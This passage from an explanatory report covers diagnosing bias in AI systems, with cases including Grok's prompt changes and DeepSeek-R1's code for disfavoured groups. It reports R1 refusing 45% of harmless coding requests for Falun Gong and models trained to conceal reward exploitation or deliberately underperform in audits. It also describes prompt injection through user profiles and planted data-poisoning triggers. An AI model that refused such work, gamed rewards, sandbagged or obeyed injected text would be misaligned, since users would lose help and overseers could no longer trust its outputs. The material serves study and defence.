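| With the old instructions, on the newer version only | The instructions and recent training were both needed |
| Without the old instructions, on the newer version only | Recent training was a cause, and deleting the instructions was not enough |

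Running the same prompts on other companies' models would test whether Grok's earlier training mattered. If those models refused to join in, Grok probably lacked a safeguard that they had. Both xAI's account of the trigger and Messing's suspicion that something was missing from the training could then be right.

American lawmakers asked xAI for some of the relevant evidence. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) includes questions about bias in the training data, tests for antisemitism before release, and the process behind the May update.

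Later incidents suggest that the three deleted lines were not Grok's only weakness. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI had to change Grok 4's prompt again a week after the original incident because the model's web searches were turning up the "MechaHitler" meme. In August 2026, users got Grok to repeat inflammatory text from their profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). That text targeted Musk, but users could get Grok to repeat abuse of a demographic group the same way.

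### Restoring and controlling the prompt

When biased outputs appear suddenly and the weights have not changed, the operator should save a copy of the current prompts and then restore the last version that passed its tests. This takes minutes and affects every new conversation. Retraining takes much longer and may not fix the problem, because the new model would receive the same bad instruction. Even if training contributed to Grok's behaviour, removing the instructions that triggered it was a sensible first step.

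The operator has to restore everything that adds text, including the code. After May, anyone could read Grok's published prompt, and users spotted the "politically incorrect" line in it. But the instructions xAI blamed in July came from a change elsewhere in the software, so a reviewer who checked only the prompt file could easily have missed them. The pipeline should log the complete text the model receives for each answer, with the source and version of every part. These logs also make replay tests possible. They will contain private messages, so the operator needs to restrict access and delete them after a set time.

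The software should block any change to the prompt, or to code that adds to it, until a second person has approved it, since someone at xAI got around a rule that required review. An approved instruction can still turn out to be harmful, so each change also needs a test on the complete system. If an instruction causes one hateful reply in 1,000 conversations, a test of 100 conversations has about a 10% chance of catching it, while a test of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. The test should include paired inputs, because users will report praise of Hitler but are unlikely to notice a slightly lower interview rate for one group.

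Developers can guard against hostile text by labelling each part of the prompt as trusted or untrusted and training the model to analyse untrusted text without following its instructions or copying its style. Grok's restored instructions did the reverse by telling the bot to match the tone of strangers' posts. Labels can fail because the model still reads everything as one text. It is safer to leave out material the task doesn't need, such as a stranger's profile, and to check answers before publishing them. The filter that checks them should also be tested for bias, because such filters often wrongly flag some dialects.

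Restoring an old prompt will not help when the text that brings out a bias is legitimate. An employer has to tell a screener about the job and how selective to be, and adding a warning against discrimination does not reliably remove the bias. Karvonen and Marks tested different combinations of model, context and warning, and found differences in interview rates of up to 15 points. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* argues more generally that working on prompts instead of training data changes a model's style but not its fundamentals. In such cases developers need to change the model, by training it further or editing its activations, and test it again with the employer's real prompt.

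## Tests that tell the causes apart

An investigator can distinguish the six causes by changing or checking one thing at a time and measuring the gap between groups again. The tests below go from fastest to slowest. Replaying a prompt takes minutes, far less time than retraining the model.

Every test needs to measure the gap on the same data. For the CV screener in the first section, that can be the original 1,000 CVs, on which the ten-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points. If the runs vary independently, the difference between two such gaps has a margin of about 3.4 points, so a fall from ten points to eight could be chance. Using four times as many CVs would halve both margins.

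### Dating the start of the gap

The investigator uses logged decisions to calculate the daily gap between groups, finds when it opened, and lists everything that changed shortly before. The list should cover weights, prompts, documents, filters, servers and customers. If the weights stayed the same, new training did not open the gap, though a bias already in the weights may have contributed.

An investigator who relies on dates can also blame the wrong change. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that made its Claude models' answers worse in August and September 2025. One began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to one model went to servers configured for much longer inputs. Complaints jumped only on 29 August, after a routine change in how the company spread requests among its servers made that fault more common. At the worst hour, on 31 August,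 it affected 16% of requests. Someone who matched the complaints to the change log would have blamed the routine change and missed the fault that began 24 days earlier.

When several small changes affect different users at different times, the combined effect can look like a general, patchy decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about its programming assistant to three such changes, made on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026. That case did not involve demographic bias, but the start of a gap between groups could be just as hard to date. Plotting the gap separately for each customer, model version and type of request makes a sudden start easier to see.

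### Replaying inputs without the added text

The replay test described for Grok works for any language model whose operator logs full prompts. The investigator first reruns the logged inputs unchanged to check that the gap reappears. The investigator then reruns them with each piece of added text removed in turn, and finally with all of it removed, in case two instructions each produce the gap alone. If the gap remains without any added text, that text isn't needed to produce it.

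A replay reveals only the effects that the investigator measures. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm in the instruction to keep answers short that Anthropic added on 16 April. Anthropic later used a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. Similarly, a company that tests its hiring prompt only for accuracy could miss a ten-point gap between groups.

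The opposite mistake is to blame the prompt for something the model learned. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models mentioned goblins and other creatures increasingly often. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Replaying the same requests without that personality's prompt would have removed most of the goblins and made the prompt look like the whole cause.

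However, the company had used a reward in training to encourage the Nerdy personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, that reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. As training went on, these mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written with and without the personality's prompt. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than the model before it.

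### Swapping one part at a time

In a system with several parts, the investigator replaces one part with a neutral substitute or an earlier version, leaves the others unchanged and reruns the paired test. If two parts are suspect, the investigator tests the four combinations in the interaction formula from the section on combined parts.

A quick first step is to send the same requests directly to the model, without the product built around it. In the Claude Code case, Anthropic confirmed early on that the direct service was unaffected, so the fault had to be in the surrounding software.

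The servers that run a model can also affect its outputs. In the 2025 case, follow-up messages tended to return to the server that had handled the first one, so some users had much worse results than others. If one group relied more on an affected service, a gap could open between groups even with identical weights and prompts.

A swap can mislead when one fault hides another. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a bug in the software that picks each word. Its engineers removed the workaround the following August, believing they had fixed the underlying problem, and exposed a deeper bug it had been hiding. Restoring the workaround would probably have hidden the symptoms again without fixing that bug. The same prompt could also work once and fail the next time, so a single clean run after a swap is weak evidence of a fix.

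### Crossing old and new versions

Suppose the screener had no gap in January and has a ten-point gap in June. If the company kept its January weights and inputs, the investigator can run each month's model on the other month's inputs.

| January's model on June's inputs | June's model on January's inputs | What opened the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 points | The new inputs |
| 0 points | 10 points | The new weights |
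| 0 points | 0 points | New inputs and new weights together |
| 10 points | 10 points | Either would have been enough alone |

The inputs include the CVs and the prompt around them, so the investigator should change each separately. If the CVs are responsible, the statistical test that Schrouff and colleagues used on skin photographs can help identify the kind of distribution shift. If the weights are responsible, the investigator should test every version of the model in order. A single jump in bias points to one batch of data or one stage of training, while steady growth fits a feedback loop.

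Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a harmful behavior that required both new weights and particular inputs. The researchers compared versions of OLMo 2, an open model, from before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The later version complied with certain harmful requests that the earlier one refused, but only if the request contained an instruction about style or format, such as a word limit. When the researchers deleted that instruction, both versions refused. Running only a replay test or only a comparison of versions would have revealed just one of the two causes.

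An old model can also show no gap for an irrelevant reason. It may fail to follow a prompt written for its successor, or it may reject nearly every candidate, so that acceptance rates can't differ much between groups.

### Checking provenance

Investigators can use records to answer questions that they can't answer by testing the model, such as whether the assessors or an attacker rejected the 30 applicants in the section on poisoning. Records can also show how many labels came from decisions staff made after seeing the model's output. A large number makes a feedback loop more plausible.

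An investigator who knows where each training example came from can also test whole sources instead of searching for individual bad examples. Twenty language models wrote the answers in OLMo 2's preference data. Goodfire reported that retraining without the examples from the four worst models reduced the harmful behaviour by 84%. Removing the 30,000 examples, out of 378,000, that Goodfire's method ranked as most responsible reduced it by 63%.

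Missing records are weak evidence of an attack, because they usually result from poor record-keeping. Complete records don't rule one out, since someone who can change the data may also be able to change the log.

### Tracing outputs to training examples

If the evidence points to training but not to a source, the investigator can try to find the examples responsible. The best-known method uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if developers removed one example and trained it again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula, which in simpler notation is

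I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and q is the output under investigation. L is the loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts a piece of text. The gradient, ∇L, lists how the loss would change with a small increase in each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights change, averaged over the training data. The formula uses H to estimate how far the weights would move if z were removed from the training data, and then estimates how much that movement would change the loss on q. A positive score means removing z should make q less likely, so z supported the output.

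For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w, which is the score it gives every applicant from group B, and four assessors gave such applicants 2, 4, 4 and 6. If the loss is ½(w − score)², training sets w to the average, 4. The investigator wants to know which scores support an output of 3. The gradient for that output is 4 − 3 = 1, and H is 1. The score of 2 has a gradient of 4 − 2 = 2, so its influence is 1 × 2 = 2. The score of 6 has an influence of −2, and the two scores of 4 have none.

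With four examples, the formula predicts that deleting the score of 2 will raise the loss on the output by 2/4, or 0.5. Deleting it actually raises the average to 4.67 and the loss by 0.89. The method predicts the right direction but underestimates the size of the increase because it extrapolates from a very small change.

The approximations are much rougher for a language model. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers simplify it or leave it out. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier.

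To trace a demographic gap, an investigator should compare each training example's score for a recommendation under the favoured name with its score for the same recommendation under the other name. Otherwise the highest-scoring examples may be about CVs in general. Sindlinger and colleagues similarly took the difference between scores for correct and incorrect sentences, and found that they could not trace two of their four grammar patterns well without this step.

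### How well tracing works

Influence methods had mixed results at best on large models in 2025. In work that Sindlinger and colleagues review, Ruis and colleagues looked for documents supporting facts that models with 7 and 35 billion weights had stated. Such documents were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Chang and colleagues found that a standard keyword search was better than their influence method at finding text that stated a fact.

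Sindlinger and colleagues then ran a more controlled test. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammar pattern or fact, which showed what the models learned from those sentences. They checked whether influence scores could find the same sentences. For one grammar pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. The best figure was only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", where keyword search reached 100%, and 35% for facts. Many of the other high-ranked sentences were related to the pattern without containing it.

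Tracing was more useful in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026). A model fine-tuned on bad career advice gave harmful answers to about 45% of test questions on other subjects. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples and retraining lowered this to about 40%. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth barely changed it. The influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them, because the most influential examples differed between models. So if an auditor traces a bias in an open model to certain examples, different ones may have caused it in a closed model.

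Reading the data can work better than using influence scores. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless conversations, and it gave harmful answers 18.7% of the time. They then removed 6,000 examples and retrained. The rate fell to 13.9% when they chose the examples at random, 12.2% when they used influence scores, and zero when a language model read the examples and picked the worst. But the bad advice was easy to recognise, whereas a reader would have found nothing suspicious in the lists of numbers that passed on a liking for owls.

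Tracing methods also measure different things. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between what would happen if developers shuffled the data and trained again and how each example affected one particular model. The two differ because data that a model sees late in training affects it more. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A company in dispute with a data supplier, for example, should therefore agree on the method with the supplier before anyone sees the results. Influence scores are best used to decide which data to examine or remove, since *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several studies found the scores only weakly matched the real effect of changing the data.

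### Retraining without the suspect data

The most direct test of whether the suspect data caused the gap is to remove them and train the model again. The developers should start from the same weights and use the same settings as the original run. They also need to train a control model with an equal number of randomly chosen examples removed, because using less data can change a model by itself.

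One run of each is rarely enough, since the model's starting weights and the order of the data also affect the result. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each removal they tested. Testing examples one by one is impractical for any large model. *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples, on a small model with only 1,024 pieces of training text.

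If the gap falls much more than in the control, that is strong evidence that the removed data contributed to it. If the gap doesn't fall, the result is much harder to interpret. Rosser and Lee studied seven broad habits that a model displayed after fine-tuning, including a liberal slant and telling users that their feelings were valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each tracing method ranked as most responsible. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. The phrase about feelings persisted although fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained anything like it. All the habits also appeared, some more weakly, in a model fine-tuned only on programming problems.

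Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits at an earlier stage and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brought them out. If so, an investigator who removes data from the final stage and sees no change should check earlier stages before ruling out training as the cause. Removing data did work for one habit, refusing harmful requests. Their experiments used a cut-down version of one model, so the pattern may not be general.

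Retraining on filtered data can also work when the target is a distinct subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that filtering a model's pretraining data was highly effective at removing its medical abilities. But *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found similar filtering less reliable for diffuse traits, and a prejudice learned from millions of web pages is probably closer to a diffuse trait than to medicine. Retraining is therefore better at confirming that a few sources caused a gap than at ruling out ordinary training-data bias.

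Developers have to run these experiments because they can't yet calculate the result. Biderman and colleagues argue that no theory yet predicts a model's biases from its training data. They ask what share of women a training set should contain for an image generator to show women in a given profession at the rate found in official employment statistics. Matching that rate in the training data does not achieve this, and no current method reliably does. Developers can forecast a large model's overall loss from smaller models, and they call for similar forecasts of bias. Paulo and colleagues have made partial progress. Their scores roughly ranked groups of examples by the harm they caused, but required a model that had already learned the behaviour.

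### What each cause should show

The table gives the results to expect when one cause acts alone.

| Cause | Start of the gap | Without added prompt text | After swapping a part | Old and new versions | Provenance and tracing | Retraining without suspect data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data bias | First version trained on the data | Usually stays | Closes only with a different model | Present in every version trained on the data | Many sources, each with a small effect | Little change |
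| Data poisoning | First version trained on the poisoned data | Stays, unless the text contained a trigger | Closes only with a clean model | Absent from versions trained before the poisoning | A few suspect sources or altered records | Large fall |
| Distribution shift | When the cases change, often gradually | Stays | Usually stays | Follows the new cases, even on old versions | New people, places or equipment in the records | Little change |
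| Feedback loop | After an update, then grows | Stays | Closes only with a version from before the loop | Larger in later versions | Many labels or ratings that the model influenced | Smaller gap |
| Component interaction | When someone adds or changes a part | Stays, unless the text is one of the parts | Changes by more or less than the parts' separate effects | Depends on the other parts | No single faulty source | Little change, unless it alters one of the parts |
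| Added prompt text | When the text changes, often overnight | Closes | Closes if the swapped part inserted the text | Follows the new prompt, often on old versions too | An edit, a software fault or outside text in the log | Little change |

### Diagnosing the CV screener

Suppose the screener's ten-point gap appeared overnight, with no new weights. An engineer restored the previous day's prompt and reran the same CVs, and the gap vanished. Bayes' rule combines the two observations:

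P(cause | both) ∝ P(cause) × P(overnight | cause) × P(restoring closes gap | cause, overnight)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the six results to add up to 100%. We assume that exactly one of the six causes produced the gap and that all six were equally likely beforehand. The likelihoods in the table are illustrative guesses.

| Cause | Chance of an overnight start | Chance that restoring the prompt closes the gap | Probability after the overnight start | Probability after both observations |
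|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data bias | 2% | 10% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Data poisoning | 5% | 30% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Distribution shift | 20% | 5% | 16.9% | 1.5% |
| Feedback loop | 1% | 5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Component interaction | 30% | 30% | 25.4% | 13.1% |
| Added prompt text | 60% | 95% | 50.8% | 82.9% |

For added prompt text, the product of the likelihoods is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The six products add up to 0.6875, so the probability that the added text is the cause is 0.57/0.6875, or 82.9%. The overnight start alone made the prompt about as likely as not to be the cause. Restoring the old prompt made the diagnosis fairly strong, mainly because bias caused by a change in the applicants would not have disappeared when the new text was removed.

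The result depends on what the engineer restored. If "yesterday's prompt" was a copy of the whole pipeline, it would also have brought back yesterday's search tool and filter. The gap would then be about as likely to disappear if a component interaction caused it as if the prompt did, at 95%. That change alone lowers the probability of a prompt fault to 64.6% and raises that of an interaction to 32.3%. The engineer can check by putting back only the new prompt text, on a test copy that makes no decisions about real applicants. If the gap returns, and disappears again when the engineer removes the text, coincidence becomes an unlikely explanation.

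### A planted trigger and a second cause

Data poisoning still had a probability of 2.2% because a planted trigger can look like a prompt fault. Suppose an attacker had trained the screener to reject one group whenever its input contained a certain job-board reference code, and a software update began adding that code to every prompt. The gap would open overnight without any change to the weights, and it would close when the engineer restored the old prompt. But the trigger would still be in the weights, and anyone who put the code in a CV could set it off.

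The engineer can check for a trigger by running the new text on a version of the model from before the suspect training and on another company's model. An instruction to prefer one kind of candidate should affect many models, while an arbitrary code should affect only the poisoned one. Rewording the text is a weaker check. An ordinary instruction should still work when reworded, but Yavuz and Gursoy found that synonyms also activated the triggers in some poisoned models.

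Two causes can also act at once, even in opposite directions. If the new instruction adds 14 points in favour of one set of names and a bias in the weights takes away 4, users see a 10-point gap. Restoring the old prompt leaves a 4-point gap in the other direction. An engineer who checks only whether the original gap has gone will stop investigating too early. With 1,000 CVs, a remaining gap of 2 points could be mistaken for zero.

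The calculation for the screener assumed a single cause, so it can't represent two acting together. To allow for that, the engineer would add rows for combinations such as "prompt and training", each with its own likelihoods. It is simpler to repeat the paired test with more CVs after every repair and treat any remaining gap as a new case.

### What outsiders can test

Someone with only public access can run paired tests, repeat them to find out when a change occurred, and compare the product with the developer's direct service or with other companies' models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) mentions an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files. Outsiders usually can't remove a hidden instruction, run a retired version or inspect the training data. ChatGPT users noticed the goblins, but only OpenAI could compare the rewards used in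 training. Goodfire's researchers could trace OLMo 2's behaviour from outside because its developers had released the data and the intermediate versions.

Even a model's developers may lack access to the conversations they need. Anthropic reports that the faults of 2025 were harder to reproduce because its privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read.

Blind audits offer some evidence of what access to a model's weights and data adds. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams who looked for the objective without being told it found it. The objective was unrelated to demographic bias, and four teams are too few to separate the value of access from skill and luck. In a different blind audit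 that the paper describes, access limited to questioning the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger comparison in which an AI investigator examined 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or loyalty to a foreign government. Limited to what a person can do in a chat window, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activations helped with some models but never matched the best prompting tools. The investigator often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. The experiment did not test access to training data.

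How much looking inside a model helps to identify a demographic bias seems to depend on the bias. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained models to give biased medical answers. Some chose lower doses for Asian patients, some favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, and others chose more aggressive treatment for young patients. An AI auditor saw ten biased answers from each model and had to work out the pattern. All three tools for looking inside the model helped the auditor find the racial bias, but one made it worse at finding the age bias.

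Without those tools, the auditor did better on models whose written reasoning mentioned the patient's group. An outsider can't rely on such mentions, since Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations in the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks never mentioned race or gender. Paired tests can still reveal an unmentioned bias from outside, but finding its cause will usually require the operator's logs, old versions and data records.

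## An unsettled case: DeepSeek-R1's code for Tibetans, Uyghurs and Falun Gong

DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, may write less secure code for people whom the Chinese government disfavours. The main evidence is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), and one attempt to reproduce its result failed. CrowdStrike, an American company that sells security software, has a commercial interest in findings about insecure code, but anyone can download R1's weights and repeat the tests.

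### What CrowdStrike tested

The researchers chose 50 programming tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. Every prompt began by telling the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers could then add a client, such as "for a financial institution", and a political or geographical detail, such as "based in Tibet", "run by Uyghurs" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China bans. These details were irrelevant to the task. The researchers ran each task five times with each of the 121 variants, for a total of 30,250 runs per model. A second language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

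When nothing was added to the prompt, 19% of the programs R1 wrote were vulnerable. The rate was 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike reports that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong made the code significantly less secure, but it gives no other rates for these prompts.

R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled such requests. R1's written reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the code, but the final answer was only an apology.

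In a follow-up test, the researchers asked for a complete website for Uyghurs, using a prompt with many sensitive terms. Every version had severe flaws, and 35% protected passwords badly or not at all. A website for a football fan club had milder flaws, but the researchers did not count them.

### How strong the evidence is

Each variant had 250 runs (50 tasks, five times each). If the baseline also had 250 and all the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference is

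√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) = 3.75 percentage points

The rise of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. That would be fair evidence if it came from a single planned comparison, but the baseline had 120 variants. Even if the added words had no effect, three or four of the 120 would probably differ from the baseline by this much. A strict correction for this many comparisons would require a rise of about 14 points.

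Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out an especially bad result, because it gave a rate for Tibet only in combination with an industrial control system. Two months earlier, Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* had reported a baseline rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no group or place named. If that figure comes from the same runs, adding "based in Tibet" raised the rate by only 4.4 points, or 1.1 standard errors.

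The runs were probably not independent either, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same task. The rise is about 20 extra vulnerable programs out of 250. Four tasks could account for it if R1 wrote secure code for them every time without the added words and vulnerable code every time with them.

Pooling the variants would give a much better test. The published lists are consistent with a design that paired each political or geographical detail with 12 descriptions of the client, counting "none" as one. That would give 3,000 runs that mentioned Tibet and 3,000 with no political or geographical detail. An average rise of 8.2 points would then be more than seven standard errors, although the results would still depend on the same 50 tasks. CrowdStrike could largely settle whether the gap exists in its data by publishing the pooled rates for each task.

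Refusals complicate the comparison because they change which tasks are in the results. Suppose R1 writes vulnerable code for 10% of simple requests and 28% of hard ones, and half the requests are simple. Its overall rate is 19%. If it refuses 90% of the simple requests for Falun Gong and none of the hard ones, it refuses 45% in total, and the rate of vulnerable code among the remaining programs rises to 26.4%, even though none of the code has become worse.

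The automated judge is another weak point. Compared with a human annotator's scores for 85 answers, it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. But that is less than one answer per variant, too few to show whether the judge was equally accurate for all of them. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that irrelevant framing can strongly affect such verdicts. In one test, favourable framing cut Llama 4's false-positive rate on C and C++ code from 90.8% to 56.6%. Code for a Uyghur website will probably contain the word "Uyghur", so the group could affect the verdict even if the judge never sees the prompt.

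### Attempts to check the result

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, the blogger gersonkroiz tested two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and found no noticeable difference in how vulnerable the code was. The result was the same with a simpler yes-or-no judge, and with 282 samples checked by software that searches code for known flaws. R1 also solved ordinary programming problems normally when the prompt mentioned the triggers.

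This is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's result. In the first test, the judge rated 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable even without a trigger. If a trigger raised the odds of vulnerable code as much as CrowdStrike reported for Tibet, the rate would rise only from 85% to 90%, and a test with 100 runs per trigger would miss that increase about four times in five. gersonkroiz also lacked a background in security and had to guess at details CrowdStrike had not published. R1's baseline was 19% in CrowdStrike's test and 85% in this one, which suggests that the choice of tasks and judge affects the rate far more than any trigger does.

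A later study, *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), tested R1 and other models on requests for code for eight sectors, including banking and nuclear power. No sector's rate of flagged code differed clearly from the rate for neutral prompts. However, R1 produced code for only 43% of the prompts, and the study named no political or ethnic groups.

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, told two American models the user's nationality, gender and experience. On average, these details made Gemini 2.5 Pro's code correct 1.54 percentage points less often and GPT-OSS-120B's code correct more often. The researchers found no systematic effect on security. Irrelevant personal details can therefore affect code from American models too, so a change in quality is not by itself evidence of Chinese political training.

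The OECD's database of AI incidents also lists the case, under the title *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*. Software generated the entry from press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Which of the six causes could explain it

The researchers created the gap by adding words to the prompt, so added prompt text is literally a cause. But "based in Tibet" is not an instruction to write bad code. If the effect is real, the words must activate something the model learned, as the company description did in the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks.

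A component interaction is unlikely to be the cause. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without DeepSeek's app or online service, so the company's outer filters can't have caused the refusals or the insecure code. The only other component that could have produced a gap was the judge.

A distribution shift over time can't explain the gap, because the tasks and weights were the same for every variant. R1 might still do worse on any prompt unlike those in its training data. The *SecDrift* results are some evidence against this, but a request for a control system run by Falun Gong is more unusual than a request for one for a bank.

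R1 could not have learned from its own users before its release, so an ordinary feedback loop is also unlikely. But it could have inherited a bias from an earlier model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's account of the training, describes how DeepSeek used its previous model, DeepSeek-V3, to choose the better answer in each of 66,000 pairs. Running CrowdStrike's prompts on V3 would show whether it has the same gap.

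That leaves ordinary training data and deliberate poisoning, either of which would have changed the weights.

### What the smaller model adds

CrowdStrike found similar and often more extreme biases in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. This suggests that the bias was present in those answers, but testing this requires comparing the smaller model with its parent. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) identifies the parent as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, made by the American company Meta. If the parent has the same bias, the smaller model may not have got it from R1. CrowdStrike tested an unnamed Western model of the same size but published only its baseline rate.

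A second control would be a copy of the parent trained on another model's answers to the same questions. If neither the parent nor this copy had a gap, R1's answers would be the likely source. The bias would probably have to be visible somewhere in those answers, because in the earlier owl experiment, hidden traits passed only between models with the same starting point.

Most of R1's political censorship did not pass to the smaller 70B model. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and three American models did not. The 70B model censored 0.15% of them, and V3 censored 13.4%. Choosing prompts that R1 had censored exaggerates the contrast with R1. If CrowdStrike is right about the 70B model's code, a tendency to write insecure code can pass to a smaller model with almost none of the censorship, so the two may have different causes.

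### Emergent misalignment

CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code may be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model went on to praise Nazis, lie and give dangerous medical advice.

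In CrowdStrike's explanation, DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions, as Chinese rules on AI services may require. R1 then unintentionally learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and it behaves badly when they appear. Betley and colleagues studied the reverse effect, in which training on insecure code led to other misbehaviour, so their experiment does not show that political training can make code insecure.

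Later work makes the idea somewhat more plausible. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip. A subject that appears in bad training examples can therefore trigger other bad behaviour in a model that otherwise seems normal.

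But the recipes were plainly harmful, whereas training a model to refuse to discuss Falun Gong may not teach it to harm anyone. If emergent misalignment is the cause, the same words should also lead to other kinds of harm, such as bad medical advice for a Uyghur clinic, but CrowdStrike did not test this.

### Three rival explanations

The first alternative is deliberate sabotage. Uren quotes a Republican congressman, Darin LaHood, who took the study as evidence that the Chinese Communist Party would use "any tool at its disposal" against American security. FDD (2025), a policy brief from an American think tank, linked the findings to cyber espionage. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. Refusing 45% of requests would be a poor way to sabotage Falun Gong, since many of the targets would switch to another model. In one of CrowdStrike's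 examples, the code for a Tibetan client was not even valid. A careful saboteur might want flaws that look like incompetence, but nothing published shows intent. DeepSeek had not replied to the Washington Post's request for comment when Tom's Hardware reported on the findings.

Sparse training data could also be responsible. R1 may have seen many good programs for American companies and few for Tibetan ones, which would fit Tom's Hardware's report that the most secure code was for American clients. But the tasks needed no local knowledge, and sparse data would not explain why R1 refuses to help Falun Gong. It also does not readily explain why the highest published rate of insecure code, 42.1%, was for a project of the Islamic State, which is well known. A general association between disfavoured clients and insecure code would explain that result better, and it need not be specific to Chinese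 politics.

Finally, training R1 to refuse some political questions may have affected its answers to harmless requests that mention the same subjects. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models refuse otherwise identical requests more often when they concern China, but could not identify why. Naseh and colleagues showed that the effects of such training spread easily. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them. The model then gave censored answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan and to some on other political subjects. It also answered unrelated science questions without reasoning first more often, although its scores on three benchmarks hardly changed.

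Skipping or shortening the reasoning could make code less secure, since CrowdStrike found that reasoning models generally write more secure code than other models of the same size. However, R1 reasoned at length before many of its refusals. Nobody has reported how long it reasoned before writing code for the different groups.

If the gap is real, spillover from refusals seems the most likely of the four explanations, because R1 is known to refuse harmless coding requests for one of these groups. Emergent misalignment is possible but depends on a step that nobody has tested.

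### An experiment to separate them

The first step is to confirm the gap with more tasks, a judge that is shown no mention of the group, and tests that try to break into the programs. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,100 independent answers for each group. New tasks would help more than rerunning the old ones.

Researchers could then compare sensitive groups with obscure but uncontroversial ones, such as a company in Lesotho, and check for other kinds of harm. They could also test R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek trained on the same initial text as R1 and then only on reasoning problems. R1's later training included a safety model based on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. If R1-Zero shows no gap between groups, R1's later training is the likely source. If it does show one, the bias probably came from the initial text.

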